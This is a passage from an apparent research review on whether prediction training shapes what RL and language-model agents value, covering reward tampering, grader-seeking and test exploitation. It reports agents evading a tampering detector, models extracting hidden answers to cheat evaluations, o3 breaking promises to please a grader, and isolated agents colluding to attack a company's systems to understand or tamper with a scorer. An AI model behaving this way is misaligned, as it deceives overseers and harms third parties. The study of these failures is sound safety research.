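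The remedies don't carry over to the reward signal either. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why rare exceptions may not be enough. If the coin is away from the wall in one level out of a thousand, an agent that always runs to the wall loses at most 0.1% of the available reward, so training on average reward hardly penalises it. Regret is the difference between what the agent could have earned in a level and what it did earn. The same agent has high worst-case regret because it misses the whole reward in that one level. In grid worlds, training methods that look for high-regret levels were more robust than training on a random mix.

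This works because the reward in the unusual levels reinforces pursuing the intended goal. A tampered reward instead reinforces pursuing the reward signal, so a method that looks for levels where the agent could earn more reward would find opportunities to tamper and train the agent on them.

*CoinRun* (2023) reports a result closer to the earlier suggestion of disagreements that carry no reward. An agent called ACE trained on ordinary levels, then kept learning on levels where the coin was elsewhere, with no information about reward there. It reportedly learned to pursue the coin. Unrewarded experience may therefore help an agent tell two candidate goals apart, although both goals here were features of the game.

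### Values and actions that disagree

Langosco and colleagues also compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The coin made no discernible difference, but the estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, so the critic had attached value to the place where the reward used to arrive.

The actor had learned something different from the critic, even though the two shared most of their network. In one test, the agent could walk through the wall at the end of the level. The critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor that followed that estimate would have stopped there. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept moving right.

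*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that actors and critics with separate representations specialise in different information. The actor benefited from training objectives that favour information common to all levels. A prediction loss might therefore affect the actor and the critic differently.

### Rewards that pass through movable blocks

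*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) separates the world state from the reward signal by using a simulated 3D world in which the reward passes through physical objects. A program works out the correct reward and sets the distance between two blocks to match it. At the next step, the agent receives the current distance as its reward. The agent can push, carry or throw both blocks. Moving one block changes a single reward, while moving the other shifts every reward after that.

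In one task, Unlock Door, small apples in a large room are worth 1 each. The agent can stand on a sensor to open a door to a large apple, which is worth 10 and ends the episode, so the best plan is to eat the small apples first. The researchers record the true return, which counts only apples, and compare the correct reward with the reward the agent received.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, trained several agents on this task. They counted an episode as tampering if the received number differed from the correct one by more than 10 at any point.

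| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard agent, reward through the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard agent with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Same kind of agent, correct reward sent directly | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. The agent in the last row had no reason to move the blocks, so its 6% gives an idea of how often tampering happens by accident. On a second task, Seek-Avoid, the standard agent tampered in 68% of episodes and the agent with direct reward in 1%. (The standard agent's tampering rate varied by about 20% across only three training runs, so these figures are rough, but the gap is much larger than that.)

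Uesato and colleagues had trained a detector that caught every tampered episode of an earlier standard agent, but the penalty failed with the new agent. This agent learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and it tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes.

These agents chose a high reward signal over apples, but this is evidence only about their behaviour after training had rewarded them for moving the blocks. What they valued before their first tampered reward is unknown. Kumar and colleagues also had to adjust the distance to the blocks, because agents did not explore enough to discover tampering when the blocks were too far away. As in Arbital's apricot example, leaving distant blocks alone was no evidence that an agent valued apples.

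The same problem arises in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026). In one of its tasks, a simulated robot arm gets an extra 50 points for keeping its tip in a small region for 15 steps. An agent is very unlikely to discover this bonus through random movements, so it typically does so only when its real target happens to be inside the region. In another task, a simulated sensor fault gives the agent a bonus for hitting the ground hard while moving fast. A standard learner that received this bonus did worse on the real task than one that never received it.

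Uesato and colleagues describe no prediction loss for any of their agents. They list auxiliary tasks among the things that make it hard to work out what an agent is optimising. They also cite earlier agents that combined human approval with image reconstruction, but as examples of fast learning, since those agents learned Atari Bowling and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of feedback.

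In REALab, the number read from the blocks is part of the agent's observation, so adding a loss for predicting the whole observation would also train the agent to predict the reward signal. Kumar and colleagues note that in real tasks, the predictive model an agent needs for its work may also help it tamper. For instance, an automated assistant has to predict how its user will respond, and it could use the same predictions to influence the user's ratings.

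### Approval for actions the agent did not take

Uesato and colleagues greatly reduced tampering by changing the feedback rather than the features. In their method, a supervisor scores how good an action would be, including its long-term consequences, and the agent tries to maximise this approval at each step without considering future approval. In ordinary approval training, the supervisor scores the action the agent just took. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, takes one, and asks the supervisor to score the other.

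Suppose that tampering adds some amount c to the score, whatever the agent asked about. The policy-gradient version then changes the network's parameters by

Δθ = α·(δ(s, k) + c)·∇ log π(k | s),

where δ(s, k) is the supervisor's true approval of k in situation s. Because the agent drew a and k independently, c tells it nothing about k. On average, the term with c is therefore

E[c]·E[∇ log π(k | s)] = 0,

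since the second factor is always zero on average. Only the true approval is left.

For example, suppose the agent does the useful work half the time and holds up the card the other half. The supervisor's true approval is 1 for the work and 0 for the card, but holding up the card adds 10 to any score that arrives.

| Training method | Average score for the work | Average score for the card |
| --- | --- | --- |
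| Ordinary approval | 1 | 10 |
| Decoupled approval | 1 + 5 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

With decoupling, both scores rise by the same amount, so the agent learns to prefer the work. On Unlock Door, decoupling reduced tampering from 18% to 6% of episodes for agents trained with policy gradients, and from 26% to 12% for Q-learning agents. The Q-learning version also needs a correction because both actions come from a policy that changes over time, so when the agent often tampers, it also often asks about tampering. The supervisor in these experiments was a network trained on the correct rewards, and it did not penalise tampering.

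The proof fails if an action raises only its own score, such as holding up a card that reads "approve of holding up cards". Uesato and colleagues consider the assumption that rules this out too strong for many real settings. They also expect that decoupled agents won't seek out tampering but won't necessarily avoid it, so a low tampering rate doesn't show that the agent values keeping the signal accurate.

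This result shows another way to stop reward from training an agent to tamper. If prediction first made the agent value the state, decoupled feedback might keep later tampered episodes from undoing that. A search of preprints from 2024 to 2026 found no experiment that combined the two.

### When failing the task is not the same as pursuing the signal

Two papers from 2026 gave grid-world agents a shortcut. *Satisfied, Not Solving* rewarded agents for satisfaction, which they could sometimes fill up themselves. With this option, 2 of 80 training runs solved the DoorKey task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. On a second task, none of 20 runs succeeded with the option and all 20 did without it. The researchers had expected 6 successes.

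*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) tested a reward found by automated search, with and without a free reset action. All 20 runs solved the task without the action, but only 4 of 20 did with it. Although the action clearly disrupted learning, the agents didn't seem especially drawn to it by the end. In the final tenth of training they used it on 7.9% of steps, compared with the 14.3% expected from random choice. This may therefore not be another case of agents pursuing the signal, though the paper describes its test based on the number of presses as weak.

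A good experiment has to distinguish an agent with an unwanted goal from one that has learned very little. Langosco and colleagues suggest comparing how well two explanations fit the agent's path. The first is that the agent is pursuing some goal, and the second is that it is following a fixed rule for reacting to what it sees. In a small grid, a path to the wrong goal was about 8 million times more probable under the first explanation. The second explanation was better for an agent that got lost and moved at random.

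### Research that varies the prediction loss

The same search found no experiment that changes an agent's prediction loss and measures whether the agent then pursues the state or the reward signal, and none that probes a value network for separate features of the two. The closest papers measure other things, though such work may exist.

*Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) replaces Dreamer's image reconstruction with a prediction of the agent's own features. The agent matches Dreamer's score on Crafter, a survival game. As with most work on prediction losses, the score doesn't show what the agent values, because reward and the intended goal never diverge in the game.

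*Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) comes closer, because it adds a loss that trains a world model to track the quantities that determine whether a task has succeeded. The agent plans by looking for actions whose predicted result resembles a picture of the goal. If the model's features leave out an object's position, for example, a plan that puts the object in the wrong place can get a perfect score. The added loss makes the features include the position, which directly changes how the agent scores its plans. But the goal comes from a picture, so there is no reward signal for the agent to value instead of the state.

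### The missing experiment

A small experiment could test the whole question. It could use a grid with two storerooms, where the agent looks into both, enters one, and can then push crates onto shelves. A sensor in each room measures the share of crates on the shelves and sends that number to the agent as its reward at every step. If a card covers the sensor, it sends a 1 instead. The world state is the share of crates on the shelves, and the signal is the sensor's number, together with the sensor and card that produce it.

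Four groups of agents would have the same network, the same inputs and the same rewards. They would differ only in what an extra loss trains them to predict:

- **Crates only.** The target leaves out the sensors, the cards and the numbers.
- **Signal only.** The target contains the sensors, the cards and the numbers, but no crates.
- **Both.** The target contains everything.
- **A lamp.** These agents predict a blinking lamp that has nothing to do with either. They control for the possibility that any extra loss changes learning.

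The agents should be model-free, at least at first, because an agent like Dreamer can't learn to act without its world model and so has no version without prediction to compare with. A later test could vary what Dreamer predicts. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) describes Dreamer-type agents with three interchangeable losses. During their first phase of training, the task reward can't shape the world model, which would keep the reward signal from entering the features through the reward head.

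Training and testing would go as follows:

1. **Unrewarded experience.** The agents watch crates move and cards cover sensors, and learn only from their prediction losses.
2. **Rewarded training.** The cards are out of reach, so crates and sensors always agree. The agents learn to choose the better room and to fill the shelves. They also keep practising their predictions on the earlier examples.
3. **First test.** The experimenters stop all learning. One room has 60% of its crates on the shelves and an honest sensor. The other has 30% and a covered sensor that sends a 1. The distal reading favours the first room, and the proximal reading favours the second.
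4. **Tampered rewards.** The experimenters turn learning back on and put every agent through the same number of episodes with a covered sensor, first 1, then 10, 100 and 1,000. After each batch, they repeat the test with learning off.

The first test only requires agents to choose a room, which they can already do. To make sure the agents aren't just reacting to an unfamiliar card, the experimenters could include rooms where the card happens to show the correct share. They would exclude agents that can't choose correctly between two rooms where the number is accurate. They would also measure the value estimates directly by changing the crates while holding the number fixed, then changing the number while holding the crates fixed.

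A separate set of agents should be free to use the cards during the fourth stage, to test whether they seek out contrary evidence, as Cohen and colleagues expect an advanced agent to do. The forced episodes show how much of that evidence an agent's values can withstand.

Comparing groups of agents by how many choose the honest room would take more training runs than the REALab experiments had. With 20 agents in each group, if 17 chose the honest room in one group and 10 did in another, the p-value would be about 0.04, which is weak evidence when comparing several groups.

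| Result | What it would favour |
| --- | --- |
| Before tampering, agents that predict crates choose the honest room more often than lamp agents | The proposal that prediction moves value to the state |
| Agents that predict both do as well as those that predict only crates | The proposal, even when prediction covers the signal |
| Agents that predict both do no better than lamp agents | The objection that the signal is also part of the world |
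| Every group switches to the covered room after a few tampered rewards | Cohen's view that evidence quickly overrides the distal reading |
| Agents that predict crates need many more tampered rewards to switch, or avoid the cards when free to choose | Turner's view that an early link to the state can protect itself |
| Probes recover the crates better, but room choices stay the same | The view that prediction improves features without changing values |

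If the groups did not differ, one explanation might be that the lamp agents had learned about the crates anyway. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) extracts a world model from the value estimates of agents that never had to predict observations. In a simulated arm task with only four training goals, a policy trained inside the extracted model was close to optimal on three new goals. Agents that earned more reward also had more accurate models (the rank correlation between return and model error was −0.98). Before the first test, the experimenters would therefore have to check how much each group knows about the crates. If the lamp agents know as much as the others, the task is too easy to show what prediction adds.

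## Language-model agents, which learn to predict before they are rewarded

AI companies already train large agents in roughly the order that the storeroom experiment calls for. A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous amount of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to reward it for succeeding at tasks such as writing code, using software or browsing websites. The model already has concepts of crates, diamonds and promises before it receives its first reward. If Turner is right about the order of learning, reward should tend to tie the model's choices to concepts like these.

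### Where the comparison is weak

A language model predicts text, and so predicts the world only indirectly. *WMLLM* (2026) cites studies suggesting that these models can approximate how an environment changes, especially when it is described in words. But a model can know a lot about kitchens and still be bad at predicting what its own next action will do. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, was tested in ALFWorld, a text-based household game, an average of 43.2% of its actions were invalid in the situation it was in.

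The text also covers the reward signal, because people write about exams, marking schemes and students who work out what the examiner wants. A language model therefore has a concept of a grader before reinforcement learning begins. In this respect, the model resembles the storeroom agents that predict both crates and sensors. If it learned about both the task and the grader in advance, the order of learning can't favour the task.

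These agents usually have no value function for anyone to examine after training. Some training methods use one and then discard it. GRPO, a widely used method, doesn't need one at all. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets an advantage

A = (r − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r is the attempt's reward and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the model tries a coding task eight times, and an attempt earns 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't.

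| What happens in the eight attempts | Advantage of each passing attempt |
| --- | --- |
| Two solve the task honestly, six fail | 1.73 |
| One passes by exploiting a faulty test, seven fail | 2.65 |
| All eight fail | No attempt passes, and nothing is learned |

A rare exploit is reinforced more strongly than a more common honest solution. If a task is impossible, only exploits can pass, so the model either learns nothing from it or learns to cheat. The formula contains no term for how an attempt earned its reward. There is no value head to probe, so evidence about what the model learned to pursue has to come from its features and behaviour.

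### Exploiting a test and valuing its result

In a June 2026 report, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

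| How METR counts an attempt that cheated | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. These instances of cheating are separating cases of a kind, because the model could pass the test without doing the task and often tried to.

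That doesn't establish that the model values passing for its own sake. It may have misjudged which strategies the task allowed, or learned that unusual shortcuts are normal in programming puzzles. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A model whose goal is to finish the task would also exploit a faulty test if it has learned poorly what counts as finishing. METR was mainly measuring what the model could do, and its tests weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

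The same difficulty arises with an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to attack primarily to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary with the same title that the agents wanted this knowledge to trick the scorer or tamper with it.

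The agents believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they put great effort into getting around this check. As far as METR knows, OpenAI hadn't implemented such a check, so the answers the agents had already worked out by cheating would have passed. This case is more informative than ordinary cheating because the agents' behaviour followed their own model of the scorer, including a part that was wrong.

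Even so, the motive could have been instrumental. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake, and an agent that only wants to complete its assignment has a reason to study the scorer when nothing else works, though that wouldn't excuse the attack. The evidence about motives comes largely from the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The investigators had so much of this text that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

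Reward hacking can also change how a model behaves in other situations. Anthropic studied this in the training of production models (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025). Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite that work as evidence that training on overt reward hacking makes models misbehave more in unfamiliar situations, because the models come to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task. Højmark and colleagues also cite it for a partial remedy, inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions permit the hack.

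The remedy suggests that what a model learns from a rewarded action depends on whether the instructions allow that action. This fits Turner's premise that reward strengthens whatever computation led to the action. It is also consistent with the model not valuing the reward signal. A model that hacks against instructions may instead learn that it is the sort of system that breaks rules, and it could apply that lesson in situations where nobody gives a reward.

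### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The simplest way to put the grader in conflict with another authority is through the prompt. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a small test in which hints about reward conflict with a direct instruction. As reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities went on, the model increasingly favoured the hints over the instruction. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, the user asks for an odd number, but other information in the prompt reveals that a grader rewards even ones. To satisfy the grader, the model disregards the user's request.

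OpenAI also reports that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task was rewarded, graded or overseen as this training continued. This happened in games and capability tests as well as in alignment tests. But talking about a grader is weak evidence that a model values the grader's approval. One objection in the discussion of *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* is that any capable language model will reason about the process that produced its input. Pretraining favors this skill because knowing where a text came from helps predict how it continues. A good predictor should therefore be able to infer when its input came from a training exercise with a grader.

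The prompt has another weakness as a test. A model may recognise a stated grader preference as a trap and side with the user because it expects the real evaluators to want that. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, avoided this by changing what the model believes before the test. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Their method has three steps:

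1. **Write two sets of documents.** In one, the grader prefers some feature and another authority prefers the opposite. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The documents look like memos, news articles or academic papers, and never describe how AI models respond to these preferences, so the model can't simply copy a response.
2. **Train two copies of the model.** Each copy learns to predict one set of documents. This is ordinary next-token prediction on about 20 million tokens.
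3. **Give both copies the same tasks.** If their behaviour differs, the difference shows which authority they follow.

The experiment needs two authorities with opposite preferences because models can treat one authority's preference as evidence of another's. In early trials, the researchers described only one authority's preference, and models generalised it to the others. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. If the researchers described only the grader's preference, a model that aims to please users could follow the grader for the same reason, and describing opposite preferences rules this out.

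To summarise the difference between the two copies, the researchers use

Δ = logit R(grader wants f, other wants not-f) − logit R(grader wants not-f, other wants f),

where R is how often the model shows feature f and logit R = ln(R/(1 − R)). A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. Raising e to the power Δ gives the ratio between the odds of showing f in the two copies. The researchers checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a model with openly available weights, which they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

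They then applied it to saved versions of o3 from a training run that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has promised a supervisor to be honest but can complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. One copy of the model had learned from documents that the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy had learned the reverse.

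| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

Both versions had learned what promises are long before this training, but the one with more reinforcement still depended much more on the grader. The pattern was similar, though it varied in strength, across 14 coding evaluations involving choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. The model increasingly sided with the grader against users or leadership, while its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

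Training gpt-oss-120b to hack its tests had an even clearer effect, raising the average shift in behaviour towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. The promise experiment used two versions from a single training run, so the exact size of its effect may not carry over to other models. The o3 results also come from versions that had not gone through safety training.

This is the closest evidence from language models to a case that separates the intended outcome from reward. The model acted on what it believed the grader would reward, even when it had learned that its developers wanted the opposite. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a terminal reward-seeker, which treats approval as an end in itself, from an instrumental one, which seeks approval to protect another goal, for example by avoiding modification. But their test doesn't distinguish between the two. Neither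 kind fits the proximal reading exactly, because a model can follow a grader's preferences without wanting to change the process that delivers the reward.

There is also some evidence from inside the models. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 internally represented easier-to-hack and harder-to-hack tasks differently, and that this difference grew during training. When the researchers steered the model away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is stronger evidence than a probe could give that the model uses the information it represents.

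### Training agents to predict the next state

Some researchers now train language-model agents to predict the results of their own actions. This resembles the auxiliary prediction objectives in smaller agents more closely than reading about the world does.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, begin with recordings of experts completing tasks. At each recorded state, the model proposes several actions of its own, and the researchers run them to see what happens. The model then learns to predict the text of the next state by minimising

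L = −Σ log p(next state | state, action).

For example, a language-model agent might first learn to predict the error message that follows an invalid date on a flight-booking website. It then learns to imitate an expert's actions, using the same parameters. Neither stage uses a reward.

The researchers tested this on eight benchmarks with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Predicting the next state improved on imitation alone in every case. These are some of the results for the largest of the three, Llama-3.1-8B:

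| Benchmark | Task | Success with imitation alone | Success after next-state prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | Household tasks in text | 80.5% | 85.9% |
| WebShop | Finding products on a shopping site | 47.3% | 58.6% |
| TravelPlanner | Planning trips within constraints | 17.2% | 25.0% |
| WebArena-Lite | Using realistic websites | 4.9% | 8.5% |

In ALFWorld tasks outside the training distribution, the success rate rose from 63.3% to 78.1%. Zhang and colleagues then trained models with reinforcement learning on three of the benchmarks, using the same settings and number of steps. Models that had learned to predict states ended with higher scores than those that had only imitated experts. This is evidence that learning to predict gives reinforcement learning a better starting point. Zhang and colleagues did not measure reward hacking in their main results, so, as with smaller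 agents, the higher scores don't show what values the models learned.

The size of the benefit is also in doubt. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* reports a rerun in which next-state prediction scored 83.1% on ALFWorld, compared with 82.5% for imitation alone. The imitation baseline was much stronger in the rerun than in the original experiments with the same model, which left less room for improvement.

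The paper's own method uses reinforcement learning to train prediction itself. The paper argues that predicting the exact words of the next state puts too much weight on wording, so the method rewards a prediction for having the right meaning. The model reasons about an action and predicts the result. A separate network converts the prediction and the real result into lists of numbers, and the model gets a reward of 1 if the lists are similar enough and 0 otherwise.

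On ALFWorld, this training alone raised the success rate from 13.0% to 32.6%. Adding reinforcement learning on task success raised it to 87.9%, compared with 81.0% for task reward alone. On τ² Bench, in which agents handle customer-service problems, the final scores were 43.7% with the prediction training and 38.0% without it. A control group received the same data and training budget but was rewarded only for correct formatting. It succeeded on 15.1% of ALFWorld tasks, so most of the initial gain came from learning to predict.

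Training prediction this way adds a second reward signal that an agent can also exploit. When the researchers replaced the similarity measure with a language model that scored each prediction from 0 to 1, the model sometimes rewarded answers that exploited its scoring, and success on ALFWorld fell to 3.6%. This is the only reward hacking in the paper's experiments, and it involves the reward for predicting the world. The paper doesn't compare how often agents with and without the extra training exploit a faulty test of the task.

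Next-state training can also erode what the model learned from text. The model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 77.3 to 67.2 after ordinary next-token training on ALFWorld states, but only to 74.9 after training by reinforcement. Designers who rely on concepts from pretraining to anchor a model's values would have to check that the added objective doesn't damage those concepts.

*WMLLM* describes a newer method for black-box optimisation, in which an agent improves a solution by trying it and seeing how well it does. The agent has to predict the consequences of each candidate solution before acting, and the prediction error contributes directly to its learning signal.

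### Reward from a described state, or without one

Predicting the state doesn't by itself give an agent a goal. Two methods from 2026 are based on opposite assumptions about whether the goal should depend on a description of the state.

StateFactory, the method in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), computes reward by comparing the current state with the goal. It uses a language model to turn both the observations and the goal into lists of objects with attributes. For each object in the goal, it finds the best match in the current state and multiplies the similarity of the two objects' identities by the average similarity of their attributes.

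Suppose the goal is a hot mug in a cabinet, and the current state contains a hot mug on a table. The identity and temperature match, so each has a similarity of 1. If the similarity between "table" and "cabinet" is 0.2 (an invented number), the reward is 1 × (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6. Putting the mug in the cabinet raises the reward to 1.

The researchers compared this with reward models trained on examples. They measured error by

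D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

where ρ is the correlation between predicted and correct rewards. A reward model trained on ALFWorld had an error of 0.212 there but between 0.414 and 0.618 in four other environments. Across the benchmark, trained reward models made 138% more error in new domains. StateFactory needed no reward examples and had 8% less error than a language model asked to judge progress directly. When agents used it to plan, their success rates rose by 21.64% on ALFWorld and 12.40% on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, compared with agents that acted without planning.

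This resembles Hibbard's design, because the score depends on a description of the state that a person can inspect. But StateFactory builds its description from observations. If a misleading observation places the mug in the cabinet, the reward is 1 wherever the mug really is, just as it is when a card covers the camera. Shen and colleagues tested the accuracy of rewards and success at planning. Those tests don't show how well the method would work against an agent that tries to deceive it.

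Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, study agents that write machine-learning programs, run them and keep the best. Running one program can take hours, so some agents ask a language model to predict how the run would go. Lee and colleagues instead train a World Reward Model on pairs of programs that have already been run. Given two programs, it outputs the probability that each would score higher than the other, without predicting anything else about the runs.

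On 12,438 pairs of programs from 26 tasks, it chose the better program 79.4% of the time, compared with 53% to 62% for general-purpose language models. It was right on 71.5% of the pairs in which it had seen neither program during training. Using it in three existing agents cut the average time per task by a factor of 4.4 to 7.5, and scores stayed about the same or improved.

Lee and colleagues also prove a limit on what prediction can add. Let X be everything the agent knows before running the programs, and let η_k be the probability, given X, that program k wins. Any method that first predicts the run from X and then chooses has an accuracy of at most

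E[max_k η_k(X)].

A method that chooses directly can reach the same limit, because an imagined run contains no evidence that wasn't already in X. (The theorem compares ideal methods. A real network might still choose better after working through a prediction.)

Another of their results shows how predicting everything can be actively misleading. Each of two programs produces one bit that determines its reward, followed by ten irrelevant bits. The reward bit is 1 with probability 0.8 for the first program and 0.3 for the second. Each irrelevant bit is 1 with probability 0.1 for the first and 0.9 for the second. A very simple model that has to use one probability for all eleven bits of a program fits these averages:

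(0.8 + 10 × 0.1)/11 ≈ 0.16 and (0.3 + 10 × 0.9)/11 ≈ 0.85.

It therefore always picks the second program, which is worse. The irrelevant bits play the same role as the lamp did for small agents with too few features.

These are good reasons to predict the score directly when choosing programs, but they don't show whether the score measures what the designers want. If some training programs had won by exploiting a flaw in the test, a World Reward Model would learn to favour similar ones, because it is trained to predict the test's result and has no separate description of the task that could reveal the flaw.

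### What a comparison would need

In these studies, every language model tested for its response to graders had learned to predict an enormous amount of text before its reward training. Several still attended closely to how they would be scored, so predictive training alone has not been enough to prevent this. It may have reduced the problem, or made it worse, since the models also learned about graders from that text. The studies can't show which, because none compares reward-seeking in agents with and without predictive training.

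Next-state training is easier to vary than pretraining, because an agent without pretraining would not be capable enough to compare. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* already includes a suitable control, a group rewarded only for formatting. Researchers could give this group and the group trained on next-state prediction the same reward training on tasks with some faulty tests, and count how often each group exploits them. They could then use contrastive documents to check whether the groups differ in how closely they follow the grader.
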